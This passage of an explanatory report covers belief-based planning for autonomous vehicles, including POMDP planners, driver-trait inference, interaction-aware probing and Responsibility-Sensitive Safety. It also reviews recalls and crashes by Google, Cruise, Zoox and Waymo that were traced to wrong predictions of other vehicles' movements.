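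QMDP's advantage is speed. *Vec-QMDP* compares nine manoeuvres across 64 sampled futures, looking eight seconds ahead, and takes at most 14 milliseconds on a server processor, or 65 with the motion predictor included. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, it scored slightly higher overall than HyP-DESPOT, a fuller POMDP planner that took 259 milliseconds. Vec-QMDP fixes the other cars' paths before its search begins, so it can't represent a driver who yields because the vehicle edges forward. Its developers acknowledge that it can't fully model information gathering, but say that the vehicle still benefits from whatever it happens to observe later.

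### How much drivers' hidden traits are worth knowing

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) is an early study that measured what a vehicle gains from inference. In its simulation, an autonomous car has to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost as quickly as possible. Up to ten other drivers differ in eight traits, including preferred speed (100 to 140 km/h), following distance and politeness, which is how much they try to avoid making others brake. The simulation rules out crashes, so the study uses braking at more than 4 m/s² by any car as its measure of danger.

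One planner assumed that every driver had the same average traits, and another knew each driver's true traits. In tests where the traits were unrelated to one another, the second planner reached the left lane in half the time, 9 seconds sooner, when both caused an average of 0.5 hard brakes per trip. When both took 10 seconds to reach the lane, the second caused half as many hard brakes.

Two more planners had to infer the traits with a particle filter. One planned for the most likely set of traits, while the other searched a tree using its whole belief about them. When the traits were unrelated, the first did little better than a planner that assumed average drivers, and the second recovered about half of the gap. When all the traits depended on a single "aggressiveness" value, both recovered the whole gap.

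This difference arises because drivers spend most of their time near their preferred speed, so the vehicle can easily measure that speed, but it learns much less about how they will react when it moves in front of them. If fast drivers also tend to be impolite, the vehicle can infer their likely reaction from their speed. The benefit of a sophisticated planner therefore depends on how closely such traits are correlated in real drivers, which the simulation can't show.

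Sunberg and Kochenderfer's 2020 study changed the task to reaching the left lane within a kilometre, and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. Compared with planners that didn't track each driver's traits, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 per cent. A planner that assumed drivers' traits were redrawn at random at every step was safe but never succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Because the vehicle rarely had to sacrifice anything to gain information, QMDP did as well as POMCPOW except when the traits were largely unrelated.

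They also tested planners whose assumptions about drivers were wrong. Performance fell considerably when drivers' real traits varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less, so it is safer to assume too much variety than too little. However, all the planners still used the right kind of driver model. The simulated drivers followed simple rules that researchers designed to study traffic flow, and had fixed traits but no changing plans such as taking an exit.

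### Which errors in a belief matter

In the merge example, a vehicle that estimates p at 60 per cent when it is really 90 still edges forward, so the error doesn't change its first move. If it estimates 97 per cent when p is really 96, it goes instead of edging forward. The effect of an error depends on whether it moves the estimate across a boundary between actions, and on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one.

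Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, a paper first presented in 2000, use this to decide which correlations a compact belief state should keep. Their example is a factory where one machine, which may be faulty, stamps four parts:

- Parts 1 and 2 each have an 80 per cent chance of a defect if the machine is faulty and 10 per cent otherwise. The factory decides separately whether to process each part.
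- Parts 3 and 4 each have a 10 per cent chance of a defect if the machine is faulty and 5 per cent otherwise. The factory processes or rejects them together. Processing earns 16 if both are good and 8 if one is, but loses 2,000 if both are defective. Rejecting them earns 3.3.

The defects in parts 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, but this doesn't matter because each decision depends on one part. The correlation between parts 3 and 4 is weak. If the machine has an even chance of being faulty, the probability that both are defective is 0.63 per cent. Treating them as independent lowers this estimate only to 0.56 per cent, but that raises the expected value of processing them from 2.3 to about 3.6, so the factory processes parts it should reject.

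Relative entropy and the other standard distance measures favour keeping the first correlation and dropping the second. Poupart and Boutilier repeated the comparison with 1,000 random starting beliefs about the machine. Keeping only the first correlation led to a wrong decision for 520 of them.

On the road, too, a small projection error can change a vehicle's decision when a larger one does not. In the earlier example of two drivers competing for a gap, projection raised the probability that both would take it from 2 to 20 per cent. This doesn't affect the decision of a vehicle following the left driver, which only needs to know whether that driver will leave the lane. In the example of two cars side by side, projection lowered the probability that both would swerve from 0.9 to 0.01 per cent, a much smaller error by relative entropy. Suppose the observing vehicle is close behind them and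 would incur a penalty of 1,000 units if both swerved. It can avoid this by dropping back, for a penalty of 2 units. The true expected penalty for staying close is 9 units, so the vehicle should drop back, but under the projected belief it is only 0.1, so the vehicle stays.

To choose what to keep, Poupart and Boutilier take each plan of action that could be best and work out which other plans the approximation could cause the vehicle to choose instead. The largest loss from such a switch, B, limits the harm from one approximation, and the total loss over an unlimited future is at most B / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The method requires a solved POMDP, which a vehicle in changing traffic doesn't have. An engineer could still apply the principle by keeping cars in the same group when a harmful outcome depends on what they do together.

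### When the other driver reacts

Most motion predictors estimate what a driver will do without accounting for what the autonomous vehicle is about to do. A planner that treats those predictions as fixed looks for a gap that already exists. In dense traffic, there may be no gap until the vehicle starts to move over and another driver makes room, so the vehicle can wait indefinitely. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

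Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead treat the other driver's movement as a response to the vehicle's own. Their program learns from human driving a reward function R_H that describes what drivers prefer. It then chooses the vehicle's movements u_R to maximise the vehicle's reward R_R, on the assumption that the driver will reply as well as possible:

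```
driver's reply:      u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)
vehicle's choice:    the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))
```

Here x is the current state of both cars. A version that treated the human's car as a moving obstacle merged behind it, whereas the new planner merged in front because it predicted that the driver would brake. The new planner also produced signals that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. In a user study, people reacted to the vehicle's movements as intended.

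This is risky if the model overestimates how readily drivers react. In the merge example, suppose the planner assumes that 90 per cent of drivers who mean to keep going will brake safely if the vehicle pulls out. It then calculates the expected cost of pulling out as 2 instead of 20, so the vehicle pulls out. The chance that the other driver means to keep going is one in five, so if such drivers don't brake, the vehicle has a one-in-five chance of a crash or near-crash.

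In a second paper from 2016, the same group used the vehicle's movements to learn about the driver. Sadigh and colleagues add a reward for reducing the entropy H of the belief, a measure of uncertainty:

```
reward = H(belief now) − H(belief after the next observation) + λ × (reward for driving well)
```

Edging forward in the merge example would reduce the entropy from 0.72 to 0.31 bits on average. The weight λ needs careful tuning because the first part of this reward counts all information equally, while a POMDP planner gives weight to information only if it could change what the vehicle does.

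Watching passively can also lead a vehicle to misjudge a driver's plan. In the simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a vehicle that never tested the driver behind it inferred that the driver wanted only to match its speed. A vehicle that did test the driver detected when they wanted to go faster, then braked to block them until they changed lanes. But on a real road, deliberately braking in front of an impatient driver is hard to recommend.

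*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) connects this idea to learned predictors by giving the network the vehicle's own planned movement as an input. Without that input, the predicted probabilities of the other driver's intentions stayed ambiguous throughout the interaction. In one simulated merge where the approaching driver wouldn't yield, the probing planner merged safely, while two others overestimated the chance that the driver would yield and crashed.

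### Probing and caution in the same planner

The less a vehicle knows about another driver, the more room it should leave. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, link the two directly. Their planner estimates one hidden number for the other driver, ranging from cooperative to aggressive, along with the variance of that estimate. At each step it requires

```
average margin in the worst 5% of outcomes  ≥  minimum margin + κ × variance
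```

where the margin is the distance from a collision and κ sets how much extra room uncertainty requires. A second term rewards movements that reduce the variance and fades as the driver becomes easier to predict, so the vehicle stops probing without needing a separate rule. The planner can violate the safety condition at a high cost, so it is not an absolute guarantee.

Wang and colleagues compared this planner with three simpler versions in 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings:

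| Planner | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its best estimate of the driver | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, without an adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Probes, with an adaptive margin | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

Ignoring uncertainty gave the fastest trips but by far the most collisions. The fixed margin had the fewest collisions but the slowest trips. The full planner had slightly more collisions than the fixed margin, but its trips were much faster.

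Its lead over other research planners is less certain. In 500 merges it had a collision rate of 1.2 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for the next best, a difference of one collision. Each merge involved only one other car, whose driver's character never changed. Computing each merge plan took 0.32 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between decisions.

### Guarding against what any driver might do

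*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety model developed at Mobileye that does not infer other drivers' plans. RSS assumes limits on how hard other drivers will brake or accelerate, and requires the vehicle to stay safe whatever they do within those limits.

The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way if others don't give it, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance behind another car is

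```
d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)
```

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula imagines that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at a_accel, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

The next table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a_accel at 2 m/s². The other settings are illustrative.

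| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car may brake at | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | unlimited (stops at once) | 95 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |

If the distance falls below the minimum, the vehicle must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

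The formula does not depend on the other driver's plan, so the distance is still sufficient if the vehicle expects the driver ahead to continue and the driver brakes for an exit instead. The computation is also simple, because the vehicle checks each neighbouring car separately and obeys the strictest limit. Eight cars need eight checks, whereas a joint belief about eight drivers can need 10¹⁵ entries.

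The formula makes the vehicle more cautious. The last row of the table gives roughly the distance it would require in front of a human driver who reacts slowly and brakes gently. A vehicle that had to leave that much room behind it would need a gap of over 100 metres to merge, which seldom appears in busy traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a higher b_max covers more real behaviour but makes the vehicle more defensive, and they want regulators to set the values. The engineering body IEEE addressed part of this in 2022 with its standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users but doesn't set their values.

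Sunberg and Kochenderfer object to strict guarantees in general, because another driver who is determined to cause a crash usually can, and a vehicle that drives much more cautiously than people expect can itself be a danger. The developers of RSS accept the first point. A car boxed in on a busy highway can't prevent its neighbours from hitting it, so RSS guarantees only that the vehicle won't cause a crash. On the second point, they say that a rule that blocks traffic has failed, and they reject the idea that a merging vehicle must never make anyone else slow down.

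They themselves criticise relying on tests to show that a vehicle makes safe decisions. People have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. Showing that a vehicle is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of testing, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A simulator doesn't solve this, because the new software might do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones. The same objection applies to nearly all the planning results above, which come from simulations.

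The two approaches can work together. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a set of checkable safety conditions rather than a method of driving, so any planner can operate within them. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulated car does something similar. Before the search begins, the program removes every action that would leave the car unable to stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as physically possible. Inference then affects only the choice among the remaining actions, where a wrong belief mostly causes delay or hard braking. This protection still depends on detecting the other car, measuring its speed correctly, and its driver staying within the assumed limits.

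## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Since 2016, companies have attributed at least six collisions on public roads wholly or partly to a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement. Most of the evidence comes from recall reports. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report the defect, its history and the remedy to NHTSA, the road-safety agency. For an autonomous fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

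The errors fall into three types:

- Wrong manoeuvre: the software expects the other driver to turn, for example, and the driver goes straight on.
- Wrong motion model: the software misjudges how an unusual vehicle moves, whatever its driver intends.
- Wrong response: the software expects the other driver to react to the autonomous vehicle, for example by giving way, and the driver doesn't.

Two of the companies in the next table are new here. Cruise was General Motors' driverless-car unit, and Zoox belongs to Amazon.

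| Event | Type of error | Result | Vehicles recalled | Days until the whole fleet had the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2016 | response | contact with the side of a bus | – | – |
| Cruise, June 2022 | manoeuvre | collision with an oncoming car | 80 | 33 |
| Cruise, March 2023 | motion model | rear-end collision with a bus | 300 | 2 |
| Waymo, December 2023 | motion model | two collisions with the same pickup | 444 | 32 |
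| Zoox, April 2025 | manoeuvre | collision with a car | 270 | 9 |
| Waymo, from September 2025 | probably manoeuvre | cars drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 56 |

### A bus that didn't give way

The 2016 case involved a car from the Google project that became Waymo. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had moved to the right-hand edge of a wide lane in Mountain View, California, to prepare for a turn. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped, let some traffic pass and began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 3 km/h. A bus was approaching from behind at 24 km/h. The car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead. The bus kept going, and the car touched its side.

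The test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop, so the prediction was not absurd. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

The car was edging forward, like the merging vehicle in the previous section, which watches how others respond before it commits. At 3 km/h, a car can stop within about half a metre even with a half-second delay in responding, so the car may have had time to stop once it was clear that the bus wasn't slowing. Google's account doesn't cover how the prediction changed as the bus came closer.

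### A car that went straight on and one that stopped

In the 2022 case, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car approached at about 64 km/h in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver instead left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The crash injured two people, according to Carsifu's *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*.

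The lane was strong evidence that the car would turn right, but only if its driver obeyed lane markings. The car's speed was evidence against a turn, because taking a corner with a radius of 15 metres at 64 km/h would require a sideways acceleration of more than twice gravity, which no ordinary car can manage. However, a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² can slow from 64 to 25 km/h in about 23 metres, so the speed couldn't rule out a turn until the car was nearly at the junction.

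Stopping made sense only if the other driver turned, because otherwise the back of the Cruise car was in the way. Cruise said that its car had two risky options and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver. Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area where they drove until it had updated the software. It determined that the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash.

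An empty Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right because it predicted that the car would keep moving, but the other driver stopped to let it pass. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox calls the prediction "inaccurately confident". This suggests that the software's probabilities were wrong, as well as its choice of the most likely manoeuvre. Drivers often creep out of a driveway to see past parked cars and then stop. Until they stop, their movement looks the same as pulling out. A planner that gave both possibilities a substantial probability would probably have braked early, which is suitable in either case. Zoox doesn't state what probability the software assigned.

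The Zoox crash could also count as a wrong response, since the other driver stopped to yield. Google's car wrongly predicted that a driver would yield, and Zoox's car made the opposite error. Assuming that nobody will yield is therefore not enough to avoid both crashes if the vehicle then swerves to make room.

Zoox suspended its driverless vehicles after the crash. Simulations and other analysis showed that the problem arose only above 64 km/h, so two days later the company restarted the vehicles in areas with lower maximum speeds while it worked on the software.

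### An articulated bus and a pickup towed backwards

The 2023 and 2024 recalls involved vehicles whose motion the software modelled wrongly. In the first, a city bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car and then slowed down. It was an articulated bus, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists three conditions for the error:

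1. The car first saw both sections of the bus.
2. The bus then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close to the car.

A Cruise car's software inferred that the hidden front section of a bus was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to this prediction instead of to the rear section's actual motion. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h.

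During the belief update, the software kept predicting the front section's movement with no new measurement to correct it. It then gave that prediction more weight than the visible slowing of the rear section. With a cruder model that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle, the car would probably have braked sooner. Cruise had introduced the feature responsible for the error ten weeks before the crash.

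Waymo's case began with a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and both collisions were at low relative speeds.

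According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), its cars incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed pickup because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. A car normally goes roughly where its wheels point, and a trailer normally follows the vehicle towing it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) confirms that the pickup was not in line behind the tow truck, but neither document gives the path the software predicted.

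The second collision adds little evidence about how common the problem is, because both cars had the same software fault and hit the same pickup. It does show that every car in a fleet with the same software may make the same mistake until the company updates it, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to misjudge the pickup in exactly the same way.

### School buses that seemed to be waiting to leave

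Waymo's 2025 recall concerned a prediction error that led to traffic violations but no collisions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After the release, some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knows of 12 resulting citations.

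Waymo doesn't specify what the new method predicted. It most likely predicted the wrong manoeuvre, that the bus would move off. The existing rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, so the new predictions exposed a weakness in how the cars made decisions. Waymo's main fix was to change that decision-making so that the cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

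On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The later incidents could have other causes, so they don't show that the prediction error persisted.

### Sudden braking, and failures of other kinds

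Two recalls for unnecessary hard braking involve prediction only in part. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible reasons why its cars braked when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up behind them: the software could mispredict the follower's path, the sensors could lose precision at close range, or the car could react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related but did not divide them among the three causes.

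Zoox's March 2025 recall covered two crashes in which motorcycles hit its test vehicles from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes crossed behind the vehicle from left to right. Zoox reported that its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, so the crash was at least partly due to a wrong prediction. In Las Vegas, the vehicle braked unnecessarily for a cyclist beside it, but Zoox didn't mention a prediction in its account of that crash.

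Some recent recalls concern abilities other than prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes Zoox vehicles that could lose track of a person lying next to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox vehicles that might not detect heavy smoke.

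Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488 vehicles, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One addressed cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions. The other addressed cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Neither recall is evidence about how well Waymo predicts drivers, because recognising a closed lane or obeying an officer doesn't require forecasting another driver's movement.

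Some crashes can't be classified from the available facts. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) described the scene when it opened an investigation, but that description can't show whether the car had predicted that a child might run out.

### Why incident records don't give a failure rate

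A recall report can establish that a failure happens, but rarely how often. Cruise came closest to giving a rate in 2022, when it reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one incident, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 5 million turns to one in 22,000, treating the turns as independent. For the articulated bus, Cruise reported no similar collision in over a million driverless miles, but the number of times its cars had followed a bus whose rear section hid the front would be more useful.

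Crashes also reveal only the wrong predictions that had consequences. Suppose a fleet has one crash in 500,000 encounters. Its software might make a wrong prediction in one encounter in 1,000, with one in 500 of those errors leading to a crash. Or it might be wrong in only one encounter in 100,000, with one in five errors leading to a crash. The fleet has worse predictions but better safeguards in the first case, and the number of crashes alone can't show which case applies.

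Official reports can miss even visible failures. In its investigation of Zoox's braking, NHTSA found four collisions to which the vehicles had contributed, one of which the company did not have to report under the agency's standing order on crashes (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Media reports prompted the agency's first investigation of Waymo's driving around school buses (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA judged that the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents was "high", partly because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week (School Transportation News, *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*). Through its own monitoring, Waymo later found the first known event of the kind that led to its recall, and that event had not resulted in a citation.

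Public crash reports usually describe how the vehicles moved but not what the automated vehicle had inferred. For the San Francisco motorcycle crash, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a narrative in which the motorcycle approaches, the Zoox vehicle brakes and the motorcycle hits it. The narrative gives no reason for the braking, which Zoox explained in its recall report nearly a year after the crash. Without that recall, a reader could not have told whether the vehicle braked because of a wrong prediction, a sensor fault or a sensible reaction to something ahead.

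The number of recalls also depends on negotiation. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it filed because NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public. Cruise filed the 2024 braking recall to close an investigation, though it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. A company with more recalls may therefore have worse software, have more cars on the road or be more willing to file.

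Benchmarks for motion predictors count wrong predictions but don't show which ones would have caused a crash. To link wrong predictions to crashes, a company would have to publish the probabilities its vehicles assigned before each manoeuvre and what the other drivers then did, in ordinary encounters as well as crashes.
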